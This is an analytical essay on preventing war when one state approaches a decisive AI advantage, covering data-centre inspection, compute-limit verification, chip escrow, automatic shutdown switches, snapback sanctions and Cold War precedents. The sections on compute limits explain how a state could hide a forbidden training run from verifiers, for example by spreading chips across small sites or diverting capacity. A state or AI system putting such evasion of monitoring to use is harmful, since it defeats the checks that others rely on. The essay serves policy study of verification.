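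In Iraq in the 1990s, United Nations inspectors had to investigate the security services they suspected of hiding weapons, and these services also protected Saddam Hussein. American officials later admitted that spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams. In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, including some of these services' facilities. Saddam therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even when he had few forbidden weapons left to hide.

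An inspector who counted chips in an American data centre might also learn how electricity reached the site, how the cooling worked and where security was weakest. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect saboteurs to attack these systems. Examining the work done on the chips could reveal how the leader trains its models, which would help the rival catch up. If the rival opened its own data centres in return, it would expose them to a leader with better cyberweapons.

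Baker and colleagues think states could accept some of this risk, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But each also had submarines at sea that could retaliate if the other attacked those bases. A data centre, by contrast, cannot move, and its owner may have no backup.

Better technology could reduce how much an inspection reveals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a system that shows whether each side is complying while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. The two sides could approach this ideal by sharing a small, closed computing centre. The rival would supply and run the computers inside, so it could trust the results. The leader would guard the building and control every cable, device and person that left it, so it could be confident that its models stayed inside.

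The leader's models could enter this centre for testing, but only short answers, such as whether a model passed, could leave. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits, while a model with a trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, contains 8 trillion. So the rival could not steal the model through the answers, though a badly chosen test might still reveal something valuable about it.

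This protects models much better than it protects buildings, because somebody still has to install and inspect the monitoring devices in the leader's ordinary data centres. The leader could keep inspectors away from power and cooling systems, but it would then need another way to show that it had not hidden extra computers there.

### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Inspection is harder still because military and civilian AI are so difficult to tell apart, as Vaynman and Tristan Volpe stress in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues. To check a limit on military AI, inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets, whereas nuclear inspectors can leave most of the economy alone. Vaynman and Volpe say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

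They suggest making military AI recognisable instead of limiting it. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" to set and enforce common standards. Military systems might carry watermarks that others could verify, run on distinct hardware, or follow particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for approved systems, help cover compliance costs, and shut other suppliers out of profitable markets.

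If the standards worked, inspectors could concentrate on military systems and leave ordinary businesses alone. But a leader that wanted to cheat could omit the watermark, so someone would still have to check that unmarked systems were civilian. Special hardware would be harder to fake than a watermark, but only if military software could not run on ordinary chips.

Under the standards, a civilian research model could still produce an invention that the leader later turned into a weapon. The standards are therefore better for controlling how armed forces use AI than for reassuring a rival that fears a sudden lead in research. Like the benefit-sharing alliances described earlier, the cartel would do little to reassure China if China stayed outside it.

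### A promise to limit training

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader promises to train no model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run at the limit would occupy about 290,000 chips for 100 days. Those chips, with their cooling and other equipment, would need around 400 megawatts of electricity. Suppose also that the leader declares 2 million of these chips.

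The rival could check the declared training runs by repeating random parts of them on trusted computers, though this would catch large falsifications more easily than small ones. If a tenth of a run's record was false and the rival repeated 50 parts, it would have a 99.5 per cent chance of selecting at least one false part. If only a hundredth was false, the chance would be about 40 per cent.

Next, the rival would check whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips did. Two million chips can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, or 25 times the limit. A leader that diverted 4 per cent of this capacity could complete a forbidden run within the year. Sensors that measured the chips' work to within 5 per cent could therefore miss the entire violation.

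The rival would also have to look for undeclared chips. Satellites would probably notice a new 400-megawatt data centre, but the leader could spread the chips over 30 sites of about 13 megawatts each, which might look like ordinary commercial buildings. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. A forbidden run would need only about 7 per cent as many. Tracking chips from the factory would make them much harder to divert, but it could miss chips sold before tracking began.

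Even if all these checks succeeded, the rival would know only how much computing the leader had used for training, not what the resulting models could do. The leader might combine several models, each below the limit, or train one model on another's answers. Harack and colleagues list both among the unsolved problems of evaluating models.

The promise also doesn't limit how the leader uses a model after training it. In the scenario that Hendrycks and his co-authors fear, the leader runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher at once. If the leader could train that researcher within the limit, it could run all the copies without breaking the promise. A rival worried about this would need a separate limit on how much computing the leader used for AI research.

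### How better algorithms weaken the limit

The limit would also constrain developers less over time, because they keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If this continued, a run at the original limit two years from now would achieve as much as a run eight times larger would today.

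To keep holding the leader to the same level of capability, the two sides would have to keep lowering the limit.

| Years after the promise | Limit that would hold capability steady (operations) | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days | Share of the leader's yearly computing needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 4% |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 36,000 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 4,500 | 0.06% |

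The table assumes the leader still has 2 million of the same chips. If it had more chips or better ones, a forbidden run would be even easier to hide. After four years, the run would need only a few thousand chips, close to the smallest projects that Baker and colleagues expect their methods to cover. The lower limit would also interfere with many more companies, including ones whose work threatened nobody.

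The pace of progress is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of about five to 14 months for each halving, so the gain over two years could be from threefold to 28-fold. The rival would be less certain than the leader, because it would know the published algorithms but not the best ones the leader had kept secret. If the leader made a large advance in private, it could keep its promise and still pull far ahead.

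Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably cannot use such limits to hold back a particular capability forever. They think verification should mainly give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could also restrict chip production or the largest experiments with new algorithms, though this would be costly.

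A temporary limit could still prevent a war by slowing the rival's loss of power, as in the earlier worked example. The rival could also use the time to catch up or make its nuclear forces harder to destroy. But if it did neither, it would be weaker when the limit stopped working and would depend on the leader to agree to a new one.

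## What could bind a leader that can no longer be punished

Most ways to ease a rival's fear work better when the leader's advantage is in some doubt. In the hardest case, both sides know the advantage is coming while the rival can still attack. Once the leader has it, the leader could defeat even a nuclear-armed rival with losses it would accept, and no rival would ever catch up or find a way around the advantage. No foreign government or alliance could then punish the leader for anything it did.

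To deter the leader from breaking a promise, the penalty would have to match the gain from domination, but a leader that can no longer be punished faces no penalty. The rival's decision then depends entirely on how likely it thinks the leader is to be aggressive or become so. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, as in the earlier example, it attacks whenever it puts that likelihood above one in five.

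A government normally protects its reputation because it will want others to trust it later. Suppose other countries' trust is worth 5 a year to the leader, and that the leader values each year at 0.9 times the year before. Trust from next year on is then worth 45 today, so the leader would not break its word and lose that trust for a single gain of 30. But a leader with a decisive advantage can demand most of what it used to get through trust. If trust now adds only 2 a year, its future value falls to 18, and the leader does better to break its word for the same gain of 30.

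Treaties and promised payments have the same weakness, since nobody could punish the leader for breaking a treaty or stopping the payments.

Some remedies would remove one of the four conditions. The leader could arrange a penalty in advance or deliberately stay vulnerable, so that others could still punish it. Its advantage might also fade, in which case a promise would not have to last forever. While all four conditions hold, only the wishes of the leader and its own people can restrain it.

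### Assets in other hands

In an escrow, a neutral party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps an agreement. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could deposit money, other assets or computing power, which it would forfeit if it used AI to threaten another country's survival. The deposit could in principle be as large as the two sides liked. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to agree to it today.

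One difficulty is that if the deposit is returned on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest's most promising answer is to deposit something the leader can use without ever getting it back. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over, and train and run its models on them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

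The deposit also has to stay large enough to matter as AI makes the leader richer. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. An aggressive government seems unlikely to give up domination to keep historical artefacts. A rising deposit is more plausible, but the leader would have to keep adding to it after gaining the advantage.

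Chips abroad have a similar problem. If the leader keeps a million chips at home and a million abroad, it stands to lose half its computing power. If it then expands to four million at home, it stands to lose only a fifth. The agreement would therefore have to fix the share of chips abroad and let the rival check the total, which brings back the problem of finding hidden data centres.

A leader with a decisive advantage might also take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the holder could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival, so the leader would have to strike the holder and the rival at once. That makes a breach harder but not impossible. If the leader would gain 50 from domination and had a 30 per cent chance of recovering the deposit intact, the deposit would have to be worth about 71 to deter it.

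The holder might also break its promise to destroy the chips. Once the leader had crushed the rival, a small country holding the leader's chips would gain nothing by destroying them and might be the next target. The leader could offer to spare it in return for the chips. A holder that itself feared domination would have more reason to destroy them, but one that strongly disliked the leader might seize the chips even if the leader had kept its commitments.

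### Penalties that nobody has to order

An automatic penalty would leave its holder no choice about whether to impose it. Patell and Guest describe systems that would lock or gradually disable some of the leader's key assets, which might include AI models, weapons or financial infrastructure, on credible evidence of a first strike. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres. They note that a rival may already have something like a manual version, because Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, has broken into American infrastructure.

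The system would need a reliable way to recognise a first strike, because a rival that could forge the evidence could shut down the leader's data centres without attacking them. A false alarm could also trigger the shutdown. Suppose the shutdown would lose the leader 60 units, while a war would lose it 20. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years is about 18 per cent, and the leader's expected loss over that period is about 11. At 2 per cent a year, the expected loss is about 20, the same as from a war, so even a restrained leader would gain nothing by accepting the arrangement to prevent one.

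An override would limit the damage from a false alarm, but the leader might use it to escape a deserved penalty. A temporary shutdown would also be safer for the leader, but it would deter less. The leader could also build new systems without the switch. Patell and Guest suggest that discovering such systems could trigger the penalty, but someone would still have to find them.

They point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a partial precedent. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Russia or China could normally have vetoed any attempt to restore the United Nations sanctions, so the negotiators designed a procedure, which diplomats called snapback, that a veto could not block. Under the resolution, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), any participant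 could notify the Security Council of what it believed was significant non-performance. The Council then had 30 days to pass a new resolution continuing the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, and if it did not pass, the old sanctions returned.

Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025. On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue the sanctions relief, while nine voted against and two abstained (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, although two permanent members opposed them.

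In law, the penalty worked as its designers intended, but enforcing it still depended on governments. Russia and China deny that the sanctions ever came back, and consider them permanently ended on 18 October 2025, when the resolution was due to expire. A year later, the Council's sanctions committee still had no chair and could not work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). In September 2026 the same two countries vetoed a panel of experts that would have reported violations. A switch in a data centre would avoid this problem because it would work without anyone's cooperation, but that would also leave diplomats unable to correct its mistakes.

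The threat of snapback also failed to keep Iran within the deal's limits. After President Trump abandoned the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, Iran complied for a while, then resumed forbidden work. China's representative argued that American pressure had deprived Iran of the economic benefits it was due. If so, Iran also had less to lose if the UN sanctions returned. After they did, Iran said it would suspend a new arrangement with nuclear inspectors, Davenport (2025) reported in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Once others have imposed a penalty, it gives the offender a reason to behave only if they can offer to lift it.

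The precedent is weakest on what matters most for AI, which is binding the strongest party. Snapback threatened Iran, the weakest party, while the United States left the deal without facing any comparable penalty. Iran's only response was to stop keeping its own commitments. When Washington tried to trigger snapback in 2020, the Council was deeply divided over whether a country that had left the deal could do so, and the sanctions did not return. The rule also required only that a participant believe there had been a serious breach, and a leading AI power would be very unlikely to let a rival shut down its data centres on that basis.

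### Staying vulnerable on purpose

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable to each other. Their Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles. It later allowed each side a single site with 100 interceptor missiles, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. This left both countries' cities exposed, so neither government could expect to launch a nuclear attack and escape retaliation. Each side checked the other's compliance with satellites and other surveillance of its own, and a joint commission handled disputes.

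The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either side leave on six months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were in jeopardy. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left the following June. Bush (2002) explained in *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that the country now needed defences against limited attacks by terrorists and "rogue states". Russia, by then much the weaker power, imposed no serious penalty.

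Russia could stay calm when the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because its protection came from its missiles, which it still had. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to penetrate missile defences. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, his defence minister described the American defences as "virtual", and Putin also wanted closer ties with Washington.

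The episode suggests that a treaty can keep both sides vulnerable for decades if neither could easily escape that vulnerability anyway. Building a national missile defence takes years and is hard to hide, so six months' warning left Russia plenty of time to respond. An AI system that located submarines or disabled their communications might be deployed with only a software update. A treaty covering such systems would have to give the rival enough notice to restore its forces, and prevent the leader from developing them in secret in the meantime.

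Mazarr wants to preserve the same kind of security in the competition over AI. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because each side was sure it could retaliate, and that a doctrine of sabotaging AI projects would reverse this logic by making first strikes routine. He wants each country to keep many ways to retaliate. He also thinks staying roughly even in AI would reduce both sides' fear of sudden defeat, though he wants the United States to ensure that it never falls decisively behind.

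A leader would give up much less by leaving its rival's nuclear forces alone than by sharing its AI equally. Suppose it would gain 50 from domination but lose 1,000 if the rival retaliated with nuclear weapons. A 5 per cent chance of retaliation is then enough to cancel the gain. The leader could remain far ahead in science, industry and conventional weapons, as long as it did not try to remove the rival's ability to retaliate. But the threat of retaliation is believable mainly when the rival's survival is at stake, so it would do little to stop the leader from imposing harsh terms of trade.

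Preserving a balance in AI would protect the rival against more of these demands. It would also require the leader to give up the lead itself, so Patell and Guest treat it as a separate strategy from restraint. The sealed chips described earlier could help enforce either arrangement, if engineers can make them secure.

Both arrangements prevent the hardest case from arising rather than solve it, because a leader that others can still hurt does not have a decisive advantage. The leader therefore has to accept its vulnerability early and keep accepting it as AI creates new ways to escape it. Some of these might come from ordinary research into sensors or ocean mapping, and a leader that found one by accident would have to decide whether to use it.

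### Whether abundance would make the leader generous

If no one outside can restrain the leader, its rivals have to hope that it will not want to harm them. One reason for optimism is that AI could make the leader so rich that treating others well would cost it almost nothing. The argument runs as follows:

1. A state with a decisive advantage in AI would become enormously richer than any state today.
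2. Keeping its rivals safe and prosperous would take only a small part of this wealth.
3. Extra wealth matters less to a state the more it already has.
4. The leader would care at least a little about people in other countries.
5. It would therefore choose to share, because even slight goodwill would outweigh so small a sacrifice.

An example shows how strong the argument is if its premises hold. Suppose that each doubling of income improves a country's welfare by the same amount, and that the leader and the rival start with equal incomes. If the leader gives the rival 1 per cent of its income, the rival's income rises by 1 per cent, so the gift seems worthwhile only if the leader values the rival's welfare about as highly as its own. If the leader's income then grows a hundredfold while the rival's stays the same, a gift of 1 per cent would double the rival's income. The leader would give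 it even if it valued the rival's welfare at only 1.5 per cent of its own.

But a leader that can easily afford to be generous may still choose not to be. If it cared nothing for its rival, it would give nothing, however little giving cost, and if it hated its rival, it might pay to hurt it. Abundance also makes domination cheaper. A government that mainly wanted to be superior to others would still want this as it grew richer, because superiority depends on what others have. Rich countries could already help poor ones at little sacrifice, yet most miss the UN's modest target for foreign aid.

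The argument is also mostly about wealth, while rivals fear for their independence. If the leader's advantage would last whatever a rival did, an independent rival would be no danger, and the leader would sacrifice as little by leaving it alone as by feeding it. But the advantage may last only because the leader stops everyone else from building advanced AI. The leader would then have to inspect its rivals' laboratories and perhaps control their chips, which they might see as little different from domination.

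Even if the rival were unsure that the leader would be generous, the prospect could make it less likely to attack before the leader gains its advantage. Suppose the rival expected a dominant leader to at least keep its people safe and prosperous, so that it counted domination as a loss of 40 instead of 100. If war were still a loss of 20, the rival would tolerate a 50 per cent chance of domination instead of 20 per cent. But the rival's rulers would decide whether to attack, and this might reassure them less than their citizens, because they would lose their positions in either case.

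Divisions inside the leading country may restrain it more reliably than its goodwill. In the hardest case, no foreigner can punish the leader, but its own voters, legislators, officers and engineers still might. Opposition parties and rival companies would have selfish reasons to limit the president's power, even if they care nothing about China, because a president able to dominate every other country might also be able to dominate opponents at home.

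For this to work, people who object to an attack must still be able to stop it. The legal checks discussed earlier would give them a chance to hear about an attack and oppose it. If AI replaced most of the soldiers and analysts an attack requires, far fewer people could prevent one by refusing to take part. Foreigners would also find it hard to predict who would win a political struggle in Washington. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy could help by giving rivals fresh evidence of whether American aims were changing. In the hardest case, though, a rival would learn too late that those aims had changed for the worse.

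### If the advantage does not last

Patell and Guest point out that the leader's restraint has to last only until the rival recovers, whether by catching up in AI or by gaining an advantage in another field. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance each year that the leader's government turns aggressive. The total risk is about 19 per cent over seven years and 46 per cent over 20. A rival that would attack if the risk exceeded 20 per cent could therefore accept being behind for seven years, but not for 20.

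By then, the rival would only need to have regained the ability to retaliate, perhaps by hiding its submarines better or building more mobile missiles. Its AI could still be behind the leader's. Temporary weakness also makes escrow more practical, because the deposit has to stay out of the leader's reach only until some years after the leader gains the advantage. The two governments could use that time to negotiate a more permanent settlement.

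But an aggressive leader that expects its advantage to fade has a reason to use it quickly. It might not need to conquer anyone, because it could make its advantage last by sabotaging the rival's projects or cutting off its supply of chips. The rival's recovery therefore depends partly on whether the leader allows it, so a useful promise would have to rule out such interference as well as open attack.

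### The American nuclear monopoly

The nearest historical test is the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs, from its bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. It did not use them against the Soviet Union, its main rival, despite several crises and some prominent calls for preventive war.

In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch offered to give up his country's monopoly on nuclear weapons. He proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry and have the right to inspect all countries. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system was working.

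Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which all states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. Inspectors might have shown American planners what to bomb. The Soviet government also expected the United States and its friends to dominate the new authority, and would have lost the veto that protected it from them. Stalin wanted his own bomb in any case, and in August 1945 had ordered an all-out effort to build one.

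When the UN's atomic energy commission voted that December, ten members supported the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet agreement, the plan was never carried out. As with escrow, timing was a problem, because each side wanted the other to give up its protection first. Neither proposal included a deposit that the United States would lose if it changed its mind halfway. The plan's penalties, like the snapback sanctions on Iran, would have worked best against the weaker side.

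The Americans had several reasons not to attack. They had few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, none of them assembled. In 1948 only about 30 aircraft could carry them. A military study in May 1949 concluded that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and reduce industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself force a surrender. The United States had also cut its own forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million, and the Soviet army could still have advanced into Western Europe, which was in effect an unplanned hostage.

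President Truman's views probably mattered as well. He regarded the bomb as a weapon for killing civilians and in 1948 refused to transfer the stockpile from a civilian agency to the armed forces. American voters wanted their soldiers home, and many officials thought a surprise attack would be immoral. These restraints were domestic, and Moscow could not be sure of them.

The United States also gave Western Europe about $13 billion in these years under the Marshall Plan, and invited the Soviet Union to take part. Moscow refused, suspecting that the money would bring American influence. Wealth made the aid affordable, but fear of communism helped get it through Congress, so the case offers little support for the idea that abundance is enough to make a leader generous.

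American officials did not know how long the monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought it might be as long as 20 years, and in 1949 intelligence analysts still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union therefore recovered before Washington felt much pressure to act. This may have helped keep the peace, but it also means the monopoly was a poor test of how a leader behaves when it can see its advantage ending. In 1950 Truman's advisers considered preventive war but rejected it, partly because they still doubted that an attack would defeat the Soviet Union.

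Because the arsenal was small, all this is weak evidence about a decisive advantage in AI. In 1948 the Soviet Union felt safe enough to blockade West Berlin, and the Americans responded with an airlift. Suppose an observer had first thought the United States equally likely to be aggressive or restrained, and had thought that an aggressive government with so few bombs would still have held back nine times in ten. Four years of restraint would have raised the observer's estimate of the chance that the United States was restrained from 50 to only 53 per cent. If the bombs had been enough for an easy victory, so that an aggressive government would have held back only one time in five, the same restraint would have raised the estimate to 83 per cent.
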